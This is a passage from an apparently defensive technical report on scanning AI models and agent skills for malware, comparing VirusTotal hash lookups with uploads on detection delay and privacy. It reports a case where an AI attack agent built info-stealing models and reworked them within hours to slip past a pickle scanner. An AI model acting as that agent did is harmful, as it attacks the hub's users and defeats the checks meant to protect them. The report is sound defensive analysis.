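The leaked data included a key for a language-model service, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that the models came from ARTEX, a cyberattack agent running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

JFrog found no data from any real victim, which is fairly good evidence that the attack failed. However, a computer that ran the stealer but couldn't write to the Hub would have left no trace there.

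Both models came with Python code that runs if the user lets a model execute its own scripts. The first also had the stealer in two pickle files, which a pickle scanner could inspect, but the second had no weights for such a scanner to examine. Like the altered GGUF models, both were too new for a hash lookup to detect.

### Writing the delays as sums

A lookup takes milliseconds, but it can produce a warning only after three other things have happened. An upload to an analyser adds some work for the hub and removes most of the waiting. Measured from the moment of publication, the two delays are:

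```
lookup delay = time until someone submits the exact file
             + time until VirusTotal's record shows a detection
             + time until the hub asks again

upload delay = time in the queue
             + time for the analysis
```

The first term of the lookup delay is zero if VirusTotal already has the file, as it might when an attacker uploads old malware unchanged. If the file is new, someone has to get a copy and submit it, and that person may well be a victim or potential victim.

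The second term includes the time antivirus companies need to recognise the malware and any wait for a new scan. A lookup doesn't start a scan, so VirusTotal's record may still show no detections after an engine has learned to detect the file, until VirusTotal or one of its users has it scanned again.

When the hub itself submits a file for scanning, the delay doesn't include waiting for an earlier victim to submit it. But if the first analysis misses the malware, the hub has to wait for the scanner to improve and then repeat the analysis, so the delay can grow from minutes to weeks.

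### How soon malware reaches VirusTotal

The best figures for the first term come from ordinary malware. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared VirusTotal reports from the year ending in December 2021 with records from an antivirus product on tens of millions of Windows computers. It found 2.1 million files that were new to VirusTotal, had at least one detection, and appeared in both datasets.

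VirusTotal received these files a median of 4.4 hours after they first appeared on a customer's computer. It received 39% of them before any customer's computer did. The mean delay was 21 days, because 12% of the files took at least three months to arrive. The true delays may be longer, since the antivirus company could have seen some files before the study began. *Trouble With Time* (2026) cites earlier research showing that other antivirus companies could have a file 100 days before VirusTotal did.

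These delay measurements also exclude malware that never reaches VirusTotal. The antivirus company had detected another 11.9 million malicious files that were not in VirusTotal's reports for the year. When van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random million of them, VirusTotal had records for only 10.9%.

That gives a rough estimate of the first factor in the coverage formula for hash lookups, the chance that VirusTotal has a malicious file on record. At most about 3.8 million of the company's malicious files were among the year's reports, and VirusTotal would have had roughly 1.3 million of the other 11.9 million on record. That makes no more than about 5.1 million out of 15.7 million, or roughly a third. The share could be quite different for AI models, but it suggests that a hub shouldn't assume most malware will eventually reach VirusTotal.

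### How long antivirus verdicts take to settle

Engines detect most ordinary malware the first time they scan it. Van Liebergen and colleagues collected every report in the last month of their study, and at least one engine flagged 47% of new files immediately. The other 53% included harmless files and malware that every engine missed.

Over the year, about 600,000 files, or 0.3% of new files, went from no detections at first to at least four later. Half of these files took more than seven days to change, and the mean was 23.8 days. Only 12% changed within a day. The researchers consider 0.3% an underestimate because they had just one report for most files and could not have noticed a later change.

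Slow detection also appears in more recent data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for testing malware classifiers, built from files that VirusTotal first received between September 2023 and December 2024. It includes 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected when VirusTotal rescanned them 30 or more days later. The researchers had to request some of the rescans themselves, and without those requests, anyone looking up the hashes would have kept getting the old result.

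Most of the improvement in detection seems to come early. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) reports VirusTotal's daily results for 1,500 malware samples over 90 days. The average share of engines detecting a sample rose from about 64% to almost 69% in the first 30 days, then stayed about the same. But the samples came from a site where researchers share known malware, and they were already four to eleven days old when the study began. The results therefore don't cover the first few days, when engines may improve fastest.

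A site also has to decide how many engines must flag a file before it blocks the file. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) followed more than 14,000 files for a year and found that requiring several engines to agree gives a more stable result, if the required number is well chosen. Blocking a file after one detection is faster but repeats more false alarms. Some engines also tend to change their verdicts together, so four detections may not be independent.

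All this research concerns conventional files, and two-thirds of the files in van Liebergen and colleagues' data were Windows programs. Engines may take longer to flag malicious files in model formats, and an engine that never examines a format won't flag them however much time passes. Even for Android apps, a very common target, *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) kept only 66 of its initial 97 engines, after excluding those that almost always reported the file type as unsupported.

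### A worked example

Suppose an attacker publishes a new malicious file on one hub. Somebody submits it to VirusTotal 4.4 hours later, and the next visitor opens the file's page on the hub an hour after VirusTotal detects it. On another hub, the file waits one minute in a queue before an analyser reads it.

The reading time needs an estimate, because OpenClaw did not give one for Code Insight in its announcement. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes PyGuard, a scanner for Python packages that takes an average of 34 seconds per package. Malicious packages take it only 8.8 seconds, mainly because they are smaller. Using the slower figure gives these totals:

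| What happens | Lookup delay | Upload delay |
|---|---|---|
| The first analysis detects the file | 4.4 hours + 0 + 1 hour = 5.4 hours | 60 seconds + 34 seconds ≈ 1.6 minutes |
| Detection takes another seven days | 4.4 hours + 7 days + 1 hour ≈ 7.2 days | 7 days + up to 1 day until a daily re-scan = up to 8 days |
| Nobody outside the hub submits the file | No warning | The same as in the two rows above |

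The one-hour wait and the one-minute queue are hypothetical, and the sums of medians are illustrations, not forecasts. In this example, uploading the file for analysis gets malware flagged about 200 times faster if the analyser recognises it at once, but little or no faster if detection takes a week. Uploading also doesn't depend on an outsider ever submitting the file, as the last row shows.

The Hub's own malware scan also belongs in the upload column, because it reads the file without waiting for anyone else. Hugging Face says this scan can take up to a few minutes. ModelShield, with a median of about 12 seconds, would belong there too. Daily re-scans like ClawHub's limit the last wait to a day if each one requests a fresh analysis.

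None of these times compares well with the 14 seconds in the JFrog case. Even at PyGuard's 8.8 seconds for a malicious package, a six-second queue would have let the stealer run before the analysis finished.

### Scanning before or after publication

A site can remove the gap by keeping a package private until the scan finishes. The Hub instead scans files after each commit, and ClawHub's February system scanned skills in the background after they were submitted. Many code registries have traditionally scanned after upload too. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes the publication model of npm, the main JavaScript registry, as open with minimal gatekeeping.

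Publishing uploads before scanning them is risky because malware often acts immediately. PyGuard scanned three months of new Python packages, and 94.4% of the malicious ones attacked during installation. For anyone who has already installed such a package, a warning two minutes later is too late to prevent the attack. Removing the original also doesn't remove other copies, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major PyPI mirrors.

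A short hold would protect more people when they download the file soon after its upload. In May 2026, a repository on the Hub impersonated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that detects personal information in text. According to The Hacker News (2026), it copied the real model's description word for word, and Hugging Face later disabled it. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* reports 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though bots probably accounted for many of them.

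The malware was downloaded 244,000 times in the 18 hours it went undetected, an average of 226 downloads a minute. At a steady rate, a three-minute hold would have prevented fewer than 700 of them, and only if the scanner recognised the malware. Most uploads attract far fewer downloads, so for them a three-minute hold might make no difference. Better detection therefore matters much more than a short hold, but the hold is still worth having if it adds little burden.

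The **VS Code Marketplace** distributes extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, no new extension or update becomes public until several antivirus engines have cleared it. The Marketplace also runs extensions in a sandbox. Microsoft (2025) adds that it scans each package again soon after publication, because antivirus databases can lag behind new malware, and periodically re-scans the whole collection. Security engineers review packages flagged by the re-scan or the sandbox before removing them.

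These checks haven't kept all malware out. Tech Monitor reports that two extensions containing ransomware became available on 27 October 2024 and 17 February 2025. If Microsoft removed both at the same time, the older one had been available for at least 113 days.

In November 2025, a researcher reported an openly malicious extension that seemed to be AI-made. According to TechRadar, the extension was still available about eight hours after the researcher's blog post, and Microsoft then took it down. The slow step was responding to the report, and neither of the delay sums includes that step.

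Holding packages can also inconvenience honest publishers. In 2025, Microsoft warned on the Marketplace that validation delays could slow publication. A developer trying to release an urgent security fix would have good reason to object.

Open VSX, a registry of extensions run by the Eclipse Foundation, has moved towards holding suspicious uploads before publication. In *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, the foundation says it had mostly investigated extensions after someone reported them, which does not scale as uploads increase. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it planned to monitor new extensions without blocking any in February 2026, to reduce false positives, and to begin enforcement in March. Security Boulevard's *Security at Scale* (2026) describes checks for imitated names, leaked passwords and malware, with a quarantine for suspicious uploads. A similar trial month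 seems a sensible way for a model hub to find out how many honest uploads a hold would delay.

PyPI lets anyone upload a package. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole cloud-computing credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. PyPI has a quarantine project for suspected malware, and in March 2024 it temporarily suspended all new uploads because attackers were uploading many malicious packages with names resembling popular ones.

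A hold on PyPI uploads might need little human work. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 91,949 packages over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms. If PyPI had held only the flagged packages, fewer than one honest package in a thousand would have waited for human review. At PyGuard's average speed, scanning 2,485 packages takes about 23.5 hours of computing time, so two scanners running at that speed could comfortably keep up.

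ClawHub could not simply copy this arrangement with the scanners it had in May. At least one of them flagged more than half of all skills, so holding every flagged skill would have blocked most of the registry. ClawHub would have to base holds on a more selective verdict, which might miss more malware.

Holding a new file until a hash lookup recognises it wouldn't work. Nobody outside the hub can download the file during the hold, so only its maker or the hub can submit it to VirusTotal. A hub that wants to clear new files before publication has to upload them to VirusTotal or scan them itself.

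Microsoft has also introduced a measure between the two approaches, a two-hour delay before extensions update automatically (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). The delay gives Microsoft time to notice an abnormal update before it reaches everyone who has the extension. Two hours is plenty for an automated analysis but less than half the median time for malware to reach VirusTotal. The fake templates in Mir2k's GGUF models also arrived as updates to files that were already public, so a hub that checked only first uploads would have missed them.

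### When rewriting a file costs almost nothing

Attackers were already making hashes less useful without AI agents. Of the 235.7 million files in van Liebergen and colleagues' data, 89% were new to VirusTotal that year, and one family of Windows malware accounted for 19.4 million different files. Much of this variety comes from malware that changes its own bytes as it spreads.

Antivirus engines handle such changes better than hash lookups do. Software that assigns malware to families could label about 62% of the new files from their first report, because the engines recognised features the files shared with older malware.

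An AI agent could make the problem worse by changing how a program works as well as its bytes. In about five hours, the agent that JFrog described tested how a component loads, dropped the files that a pickle scanner would inspect, and built a second stealer that looked for the settings of a particular kind of model server. A signature or similarity hash made from the first model might not have matched the second. This is one campaign, and a competent person could have made the same changes, but an agent can repeat the process many times at little cost.

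If an attacker replaces a file at regular intervals, the share of the time during which a scanner's warning applies to the current version is:

```
share of time with a warning = 1 − delay / time between versions
```

If the submission delay is longer than the interval between versions, the share is zero. With a new version every five hours and a submission delay of 4.4 hours, a lookup could provide a warning for at most 12% of the time, even if engines flagged each version immediately and the hub queried them without delay. The 94-second upload in the example would provide a warning for 99.5% of the time, but only if the analyser recognised every version. The agent's second model produced no warning, which suggests that the analyser is unlikely to do so.

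An attacker can also change what an uploaded file downloads without changing the file itself, as the publisher of the TradingView skills on ClawHub could. The CyberSec Guru reports that the fake Privacy Filter fetched its malware through a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could replace the malware without editing the repository. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the campaign, found that one of the later files varied slightly over time. A hash lookup could identify copies of the downloader on the Hub, but it would not show what the downloader was fetching on a given day.

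Hashes of a file's structure can help when an attacker changes only minor details. VirusTotal calculates one, called vhash, from features such as a program's size, sections and imported functions. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped files by vhash and found 190,000 with no detections in groups where engines had flagged most of the other files. These files were probably malicious, and an analyst could have investigated them without waiting for an engine to flag them. However, VirusTotal doesn't calculate a vhash for every file type, and a thorough rewrite would change the file's structure too.

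Rewriting malware takes little effort, but testing the new version safely is harder. The agent in JFrog's report leaked its keys and its list of tasks because it tested the first stealer on its own machine. A more careful operator would test in an empty sandbox, so defenders can't count on seeing that mistake often.

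## What a lookup reveals and what an upload hands over

When a site looks up a file's hash, it sends VirusTotal 32 bytes, from which nobody can reconstruct a model or a skill. If it uploads the file instead, VirusTotal gets a copy to keep and share with other companies. That does the owner little harm if anyone can already download the file, but an ordinary upload of a private model or an internal tool comes close to publishing it.

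### Who gets a copy of an uploaded file

Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms* govern VirusTotal. People who submit a file keep ownership of it but give Google and those it works with a perpetual, irrevocable licence to store, modify, publish and distribute the contents. The terms tell users to upload only what they wish to share publicly. They ban all personal data, and they ban knowingly submitting confidential or commercially sensitive data without lawful permission.

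Submitters must also confirm that they own the file or have the right to share it irrevocably. A hub uploads other people's work, so it needs their agreement, presumably through its own terms of service.

VirusTotal's *Historic Privacy Policy* (2022) took effect in January 2023 and has since been replaced. Under that policy, the public could look up a file by its hash but not obtain it. Security partners and paying customers could get the raw file, along with the submitter's city, country and a scrambled identifier. If one partner's engine flagged a file, VirusTotal sent the file to every partner whose engine had missed it.

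This sharing is a large part of VirusTotal's value. A hub that uploads a new malicious model helps antivirus companies detect it on other sites, whereas a hash lookup gives them no file to study.

Access is not very expensive for a company: VirusTotal (2025) listed a small-team plan with file downloading from $5,000 a year. A VirusTotal representative told Claims Journal (2019) that the company screens all customers and cuts off those who abuse the data. The audience for an uploaded file is therefore limited, but it includes many organisations the file's owner has never heard of.

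The terms set no date for deleting an ordinary submission. Google may remove any file at its own discretion, and VirusTotal asks people who have accidentally uploaded something confidential to use its contact form. It promises to do everything it can, but it gives no deadline and does not guarantee removal. Deleting VirusTotal's copy also doesn't delete copies that customers have already downloaded.

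Google promises not to train generative AI models on "Customer Data" without permission, but the terms exclude files submitted to VirusTotal from that definition. A company therefore can't rely on the promise to protect its uploads, although the exclusion doesn't show that Google trains models on them.

### Confidential files that people uploaded by mistake

On 29 June 2023, a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a file to the platform that listed Premium customers, including company names and administrators' email addresses, according to VirusTotal's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023). Only partners and corporate clients could access the file, and VirusTotal removed it within an hour.

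VirusTotal apparently deleted the list too late, and someone had presumably already downloaded it. News of the exposure broke in July. SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Provides Clarifications on Data Leak Affecting Premium Accounts* reports that it affected 5,600 customers. Some of the records concerned the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Automatic uploads can repeatedly expose confidential files. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* describes a March 2022 warning from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The agency had noticed organisations automatically or semi-automatically uploading suspicious email attachments, some of which were confidential.

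A post by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, describes research that found many private login keys on VirusTotal, as well as configuration files containing database passwords. The post attributes the leaks to security products that submit every file they encounter, and notes that a sandbox can't execute a text file. That would be a good reason for most companies to stop uploading text, but not when scanning agent skills, because their text may contain the attack and Code Insight has to analyse it.

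Other people do search VirusTotal for such material. Help Net Security's *VirusTotal Hacking* reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach used a €600 licence to find more than a million stolen credentials there. They urged Google to find and remove files containing sensitive user data, and to block new uploads of them.

### Private scanning

VirusTotal sells a private alternative to its ordinary uploads. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the file stays on VirusTotal's infrastructure, and nobody outside the customer's organisation can see it or the report. VirusTotal usually deletes both after 24 hours. The customer can choose a different retention period, pick a storage region, or delete the file sooner.

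| | Ordinary upload | Private scan |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get the file | Security partners and paying customers | Permitted users in the customer's organisation |
| Retention | No stated end date | Usually 24 hours |
| Antivirus verdicts | Yes, from more than 70 scanners | None |
| Other analysis | Sandboxes, rules and AI | Sandboxes, rules and AI |
| Price | Free for individuals; paid plans for heavier use | Paid only |

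The main technical drawback of a private scan is that it lacks antivirus verdicts, so it is a poor way to check whether dozens of engines recognise an ordinary trojan. It may still detect the trojan by running it or comparing it with known malware.

VirusTotal's small-team plan, from $5,000 a year, includes private scanning, but the company describes it as non-commercial and for low to moderate use. A commercial hub that wanted to scan thousands of private files a day would need a different arrangement, and the price list has no figure for one.

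Private scans also take longer than reading a file. VirusTotal says the sandbox stage takes seven minutes on average, with a range of four to 15. Analysing the network traffic then takes two to five minutes, so a typical scan would finish in roughly nine to 12 minutes. VirusTotal normally deletes the file after a day, so a hub that wanted daily re-scans would have to change the retention period or keep resending the file.

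VirusTotal recommends unpacking archives and scanning each file separately, because its static analysis works best on single files. Scanning a skill this way could separate an instruction for the agent to run a script from the script itself.

A private scan stops being private if somebody also sends the file through VirusTotal's ordinary service. ReversingLabs' *Privacy & Data Sharing* describes a similar rule, under which other customers can download a private file once it arrives from a public source. OPSWAT's *Private Scanning and Private Processing with MetaDefender Cloud APIs* describes another paid option, which removes files immediately after analysis and shows the results only to the submitter.

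### Checking the hash before uploading

VirusTotal now runs a service that AI agents can use to look up and submit files. When an agent submits a file, the service first checks whether VirusTotal has its hash. If so, the agent gets the existing report. Only files confirmed as unknown are uploaded to VirusTotal.

An agent can make 60 queries a minute and 1,000 a day, so at the maximum rate it would use up its daily queries in about 17 minutes. Looking up the same file twice counts as two queries, even if VirusTotal has no report on it. An agent can also attempt 20 uploads a minute and 500 a day.

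These limits should be enough for one person's downloads, but not for a hub. At 1,000 lookups a day, checking one file from each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories would take almost nine years. VirusTotal forbids creating extra accounts to avoid the limits.

Checking the hash first saves time and bandwidth but does little for privacy. If VirusTotal already has a file, uploading it again would reveal little. The files it doesn't have are the most likely to be private, and those are the ones the service uploads.

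VirusTotal instructs the agent that ordinary submissions are "not confidential" and that it should upload a file only when the user explicitly asks. If the file might contain private documents, a company's code, passwords or personal details, the agent should first tell the user that others will receive it and get their permission. The upload tools don't request confirmation themselves, so the user depends on the agent following these instructions and on the permission settings of the program that runs it.

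Two community plugins put more of the policy into software. An April post on the same blog page as VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) introduces them as experiments, not official VirusTotal releases. To avoid uploading private prompts, the OpenClaw plugin by default only looks up the hashes of instruction files such as SKILL.md. It asks for consent before uploading PDFs, office documents and unknown archives.

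The other plugin, for an agent called Hermes, automatically uploads compiled programs but never scripts, source code or ordinary text. It also has a list of files not to upload, including common password and key files. These defaults are sensible for a private computer, but not for a registry that has to judge new skills.

### What a hash gives away

When someone looks up a file that VirusTotal already has, VirusTotal learns when they asked and that they probably have the file, or at least its hash. According to its historic privacy policy, VirusTotal logged the IP address and browser details for every sample that people submitted or requested. A series of lookups from one company could therefore reveal which public models it was using, or that it had found particular malware on its computers.

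The company risks less if it looks up a model that it trained itself and never shared. VirusTotal receives a hash that matches nothing and can't recover the weights from it. But if the file later leaks and somebody uploads it, VirusTotal could in principle search its logs to see who had looked it up before.

A hash does little to hide a file's contents when the file has only a few plausible versions. Suppose a settings file is identical for every customer except for a four-digit PIN. Anyone who has the hash and knows the rest of the file can hash all 10,000 versions in well under a second and find the PIN. This method can't realistically recover a model's weights or a long random password.

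VirusTotal's paying customers can also view lookup and submission activity for files similar to one they are studying, according to its documentation. The documentation doesn't say how much this reveals about the people who made the requests.

The Hugging Face Hub appears to send the request to VirusTotal when a visitor opens a file's page. If the request comes from Hugging Face's own servers, VirusTotal sees their address instead of the visitor's. It then learns that somebody opened a public file's page, which is much less sensitive than learning who did.

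### Sending only the beginning of the hash

A service can learn less if the client sends only the first part of a hash. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, uses this method for web addresses. In the traditional version, the browser hashes an address with SHA-256 and compares the first four bytes of the hash with a list stored on the device. If they match an entry, the browser sends those four bytes to Google, which returns every full hash on its danger list that begins with them. The browser then checks for itself whether the address's full hash is among those returned.

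The same method would work for files. The SHA-256 hash of the text "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. In this example, the verdicts and the second hash are invented:

```
asker sends:      2cf24dba

service returns:  2cf24dba 5fb0a30e...   malicious
                  2cf24dba 91c7e04d...   malicious
```

The asker compares the complete hashes and finds that the first one matches. The service can't tell from the request whether the asker has the first file, the second, or some other file whose hash begins the same way.

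How well this hides the file depends on how many known files share the prefix. VirusTotal has more than 2 billion files, and there are about 4.29 billion possible four-byte prefixes. The average number of other recorded files with the same prefix would therefore be less than one. A shorter prefix would hide more but make the reply longer:

| Prefix length (hexadecimal digits) | Average number of other recorded files | Average size of their hashes |
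|---|---|---|
| 8 (four bytes) | 0.47 | 15 bytes |
| 6 | 119 | 3.8 KB |
| 5 | 1,907 | 61 KB |
| 4 | 30,518 | 977 KB |

Five digits might be a reasonable compromise, but the 1,907 files would not be equally likely. One might be a popular language model and the rest old Windows programs. If the request came from an AI company, VirusTotal could make a good guess at which file it was for.

Looking up several files from the same repository makes guessing easier still. A model repository might contain weights, a tokenizer and some scripts, and each file's prefix would match many recorded files, but probably only one repository would contain matches for all of them. VirusTotal would also see the asker's IP address unless a relay hid it. A newer version of Safe Browsing uses a relay run by another company, so Google receives the prefix without the browser's IP address.

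VirusTotal doesn't appear to offer prefix lookups. A hub could avoid revealing individual queries by keeping a complete list of hashes on its own machines, if VirusTotal agreed to supply one. At 32 bytes each, 2 billion hashes take up only 64 GB, and 2 million new files would add about 64 MB a day. The hub would also need regular updates to the verdicts.

### Four situations

| File | What a lookup reveals | What an ordinary upload adds |
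|---|---|---|
| Public model | That somebody is interested in it | A lasting copy of something already public |
| Public skill | That somebody is interested in it | A lasting copy, with information about the publisher |
| File in a private company repository | Whether the company has a known file | The company's own work, available to partners and paying customers |
| Bundle containing passwords or personal data | Usually nothing about the contents | The passwords or data |

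Uploading a **public model** carries little privacy risk, because anyone with access to VirusTotal's copy could have downloaded the model from the hub. The owner mainly loses control over deletion, since they can remove the model from the hub but can't count on removing it from VirusTotal. The model's size is usually a much bigger obstacle to uploading it than privacy is.

Much the same applies to a public skill on ClawHub. The bundle that ClawHub sent to VirusTotal included the publisher's details and version history, so a copy of those may also remain after the publisher deletes the skill. This seems reasonable for checking instructions that other people's agents will follow, provided that publishers know beforehand. If a registry scans skills before publication, it should also tell publishers that VirusTotal's partners and customers may see a skill before the public does, even if it fails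 the check and is never published.

Uploading files from a private company repository could reveal malware in a new file, but it could also give outsiders a model that cost the company millions to train. A lookup is much safer but least useful here, because a model that only the company has won't be in the database. It can still catch a known malicious file that an employee has copied into the repository.

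It is unclear whether Hugging Face's lookups cover private repositories, because xcid and bquintero mention only public ones in their announcement and don't say that private ones are excluded. A company therefore can't be sure that VirusTotal has checked its private files, or that their hashes never leave the Hub. Either way, the promise not to send file contents would prevent the more serious disclosure.

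Uploading a **bundle that accidentally contains passwords or personal data** can do harm even if the owner is happy to share the code. VirusTotal has found passwords or keys written directly into some OpenClaw skills. If the skill is already public, the owner should assume that the password has leaked and change it immediately. Publishing the skill caused the original leak, but the upload makes deleting the skill from ClawHub less effective.

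If the bundle is private or awaiting publication, the upload itself may cause the leak. A registry could prevent many of these leaks by searching for passwords and keys before sending anything to VirusTotal. It could then return any bundle containing them to the publisher to fix before anyone else saw it. Personal data is harder to find automatically and, unlike a password, can't be replaced.

### Ways to avoid an ordinary upload

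A hub can scan private files on its own machines, so nobody outside the hub receives the contents. It can still look up hashes in VirusTotal if the owner agrees. Local scanning takes computing time and maintenance, and it gives results from fewer antivirus engines. ClamAV is one engine, whereas an ordinary VirusTotal upload gets results from dozens. Runtime analysis takes more resources, though a large hub could probably provide them.

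Paying for private scans gives the hub access to better sandboxes and more tools without sharing the file with VirusTotal's customers, but Google still receives it. A company whose contracts prohibit sending a model to any outside service couldn't use this option, even if Google deleted the copy quickly.

A company could also send only the code. For a GGUF model, this could mean the chat template and other metadata, which are normally a tiny fraction of the file. For a pickle, it could mean the instructions and imported functions. An analyser could read these parts quickly, without the company sharing the weights that make the model valuable.

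The extractor can leave out the malware, though. In Mir2k's altered models, the hidden program came after the weights. An extractor that took only the template would have found the harmful command but missed the program. It would also need to extract any unexplained data in the file.

Extraction also protects the wrong part of some packages, because a company may care more about its scripts and prompts than about weights it copied from a public model. Passwords are usually in scripts and settings files, so they would be sent too. The hub could replace them with placeholders before an LLM read the code, but a missed password would still leave the company's control.

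### When the file is too large to send

Many models are too large for ordinary uploads, regardless of privacy. VirusTotal has long limited uploads to 650 MB. A 6.6 GB language model is about ten times that limit, and a 14 GB one is more than 20 times. Skills are so small that the limit should rarely affect them.

Other services also do less with large files. ReversingLabs provides all of its metadata for files up to 400 MB and a reduced set for files up to 2 GB. Above that, it provides only the file's size and source, which would not help a hub decide whether a model is malicious.

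A higher limit would not solve the whole problem. Sending 6.6 GB at 100 MB per second takes 66 seconds, which is tolerable for one model. If 70 engines then each read the whole file, they would process a total of 462 GB, almost all of it weights they were not designed to interpret. Sending Hugging Face's 2.56 petabytes of GGUF files would cost $128,000 at a hypothetical five cents per gigabyte, excluding the cost of analysis.

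Splitting a model into smaller files can get each part under a size limit, but the parts have new hashes, and a scanner may no longer recognise the format. It makes more sense to scan a large model where the hub already stores it and send only small suspicious parts elsewhere, if the owner permits it.
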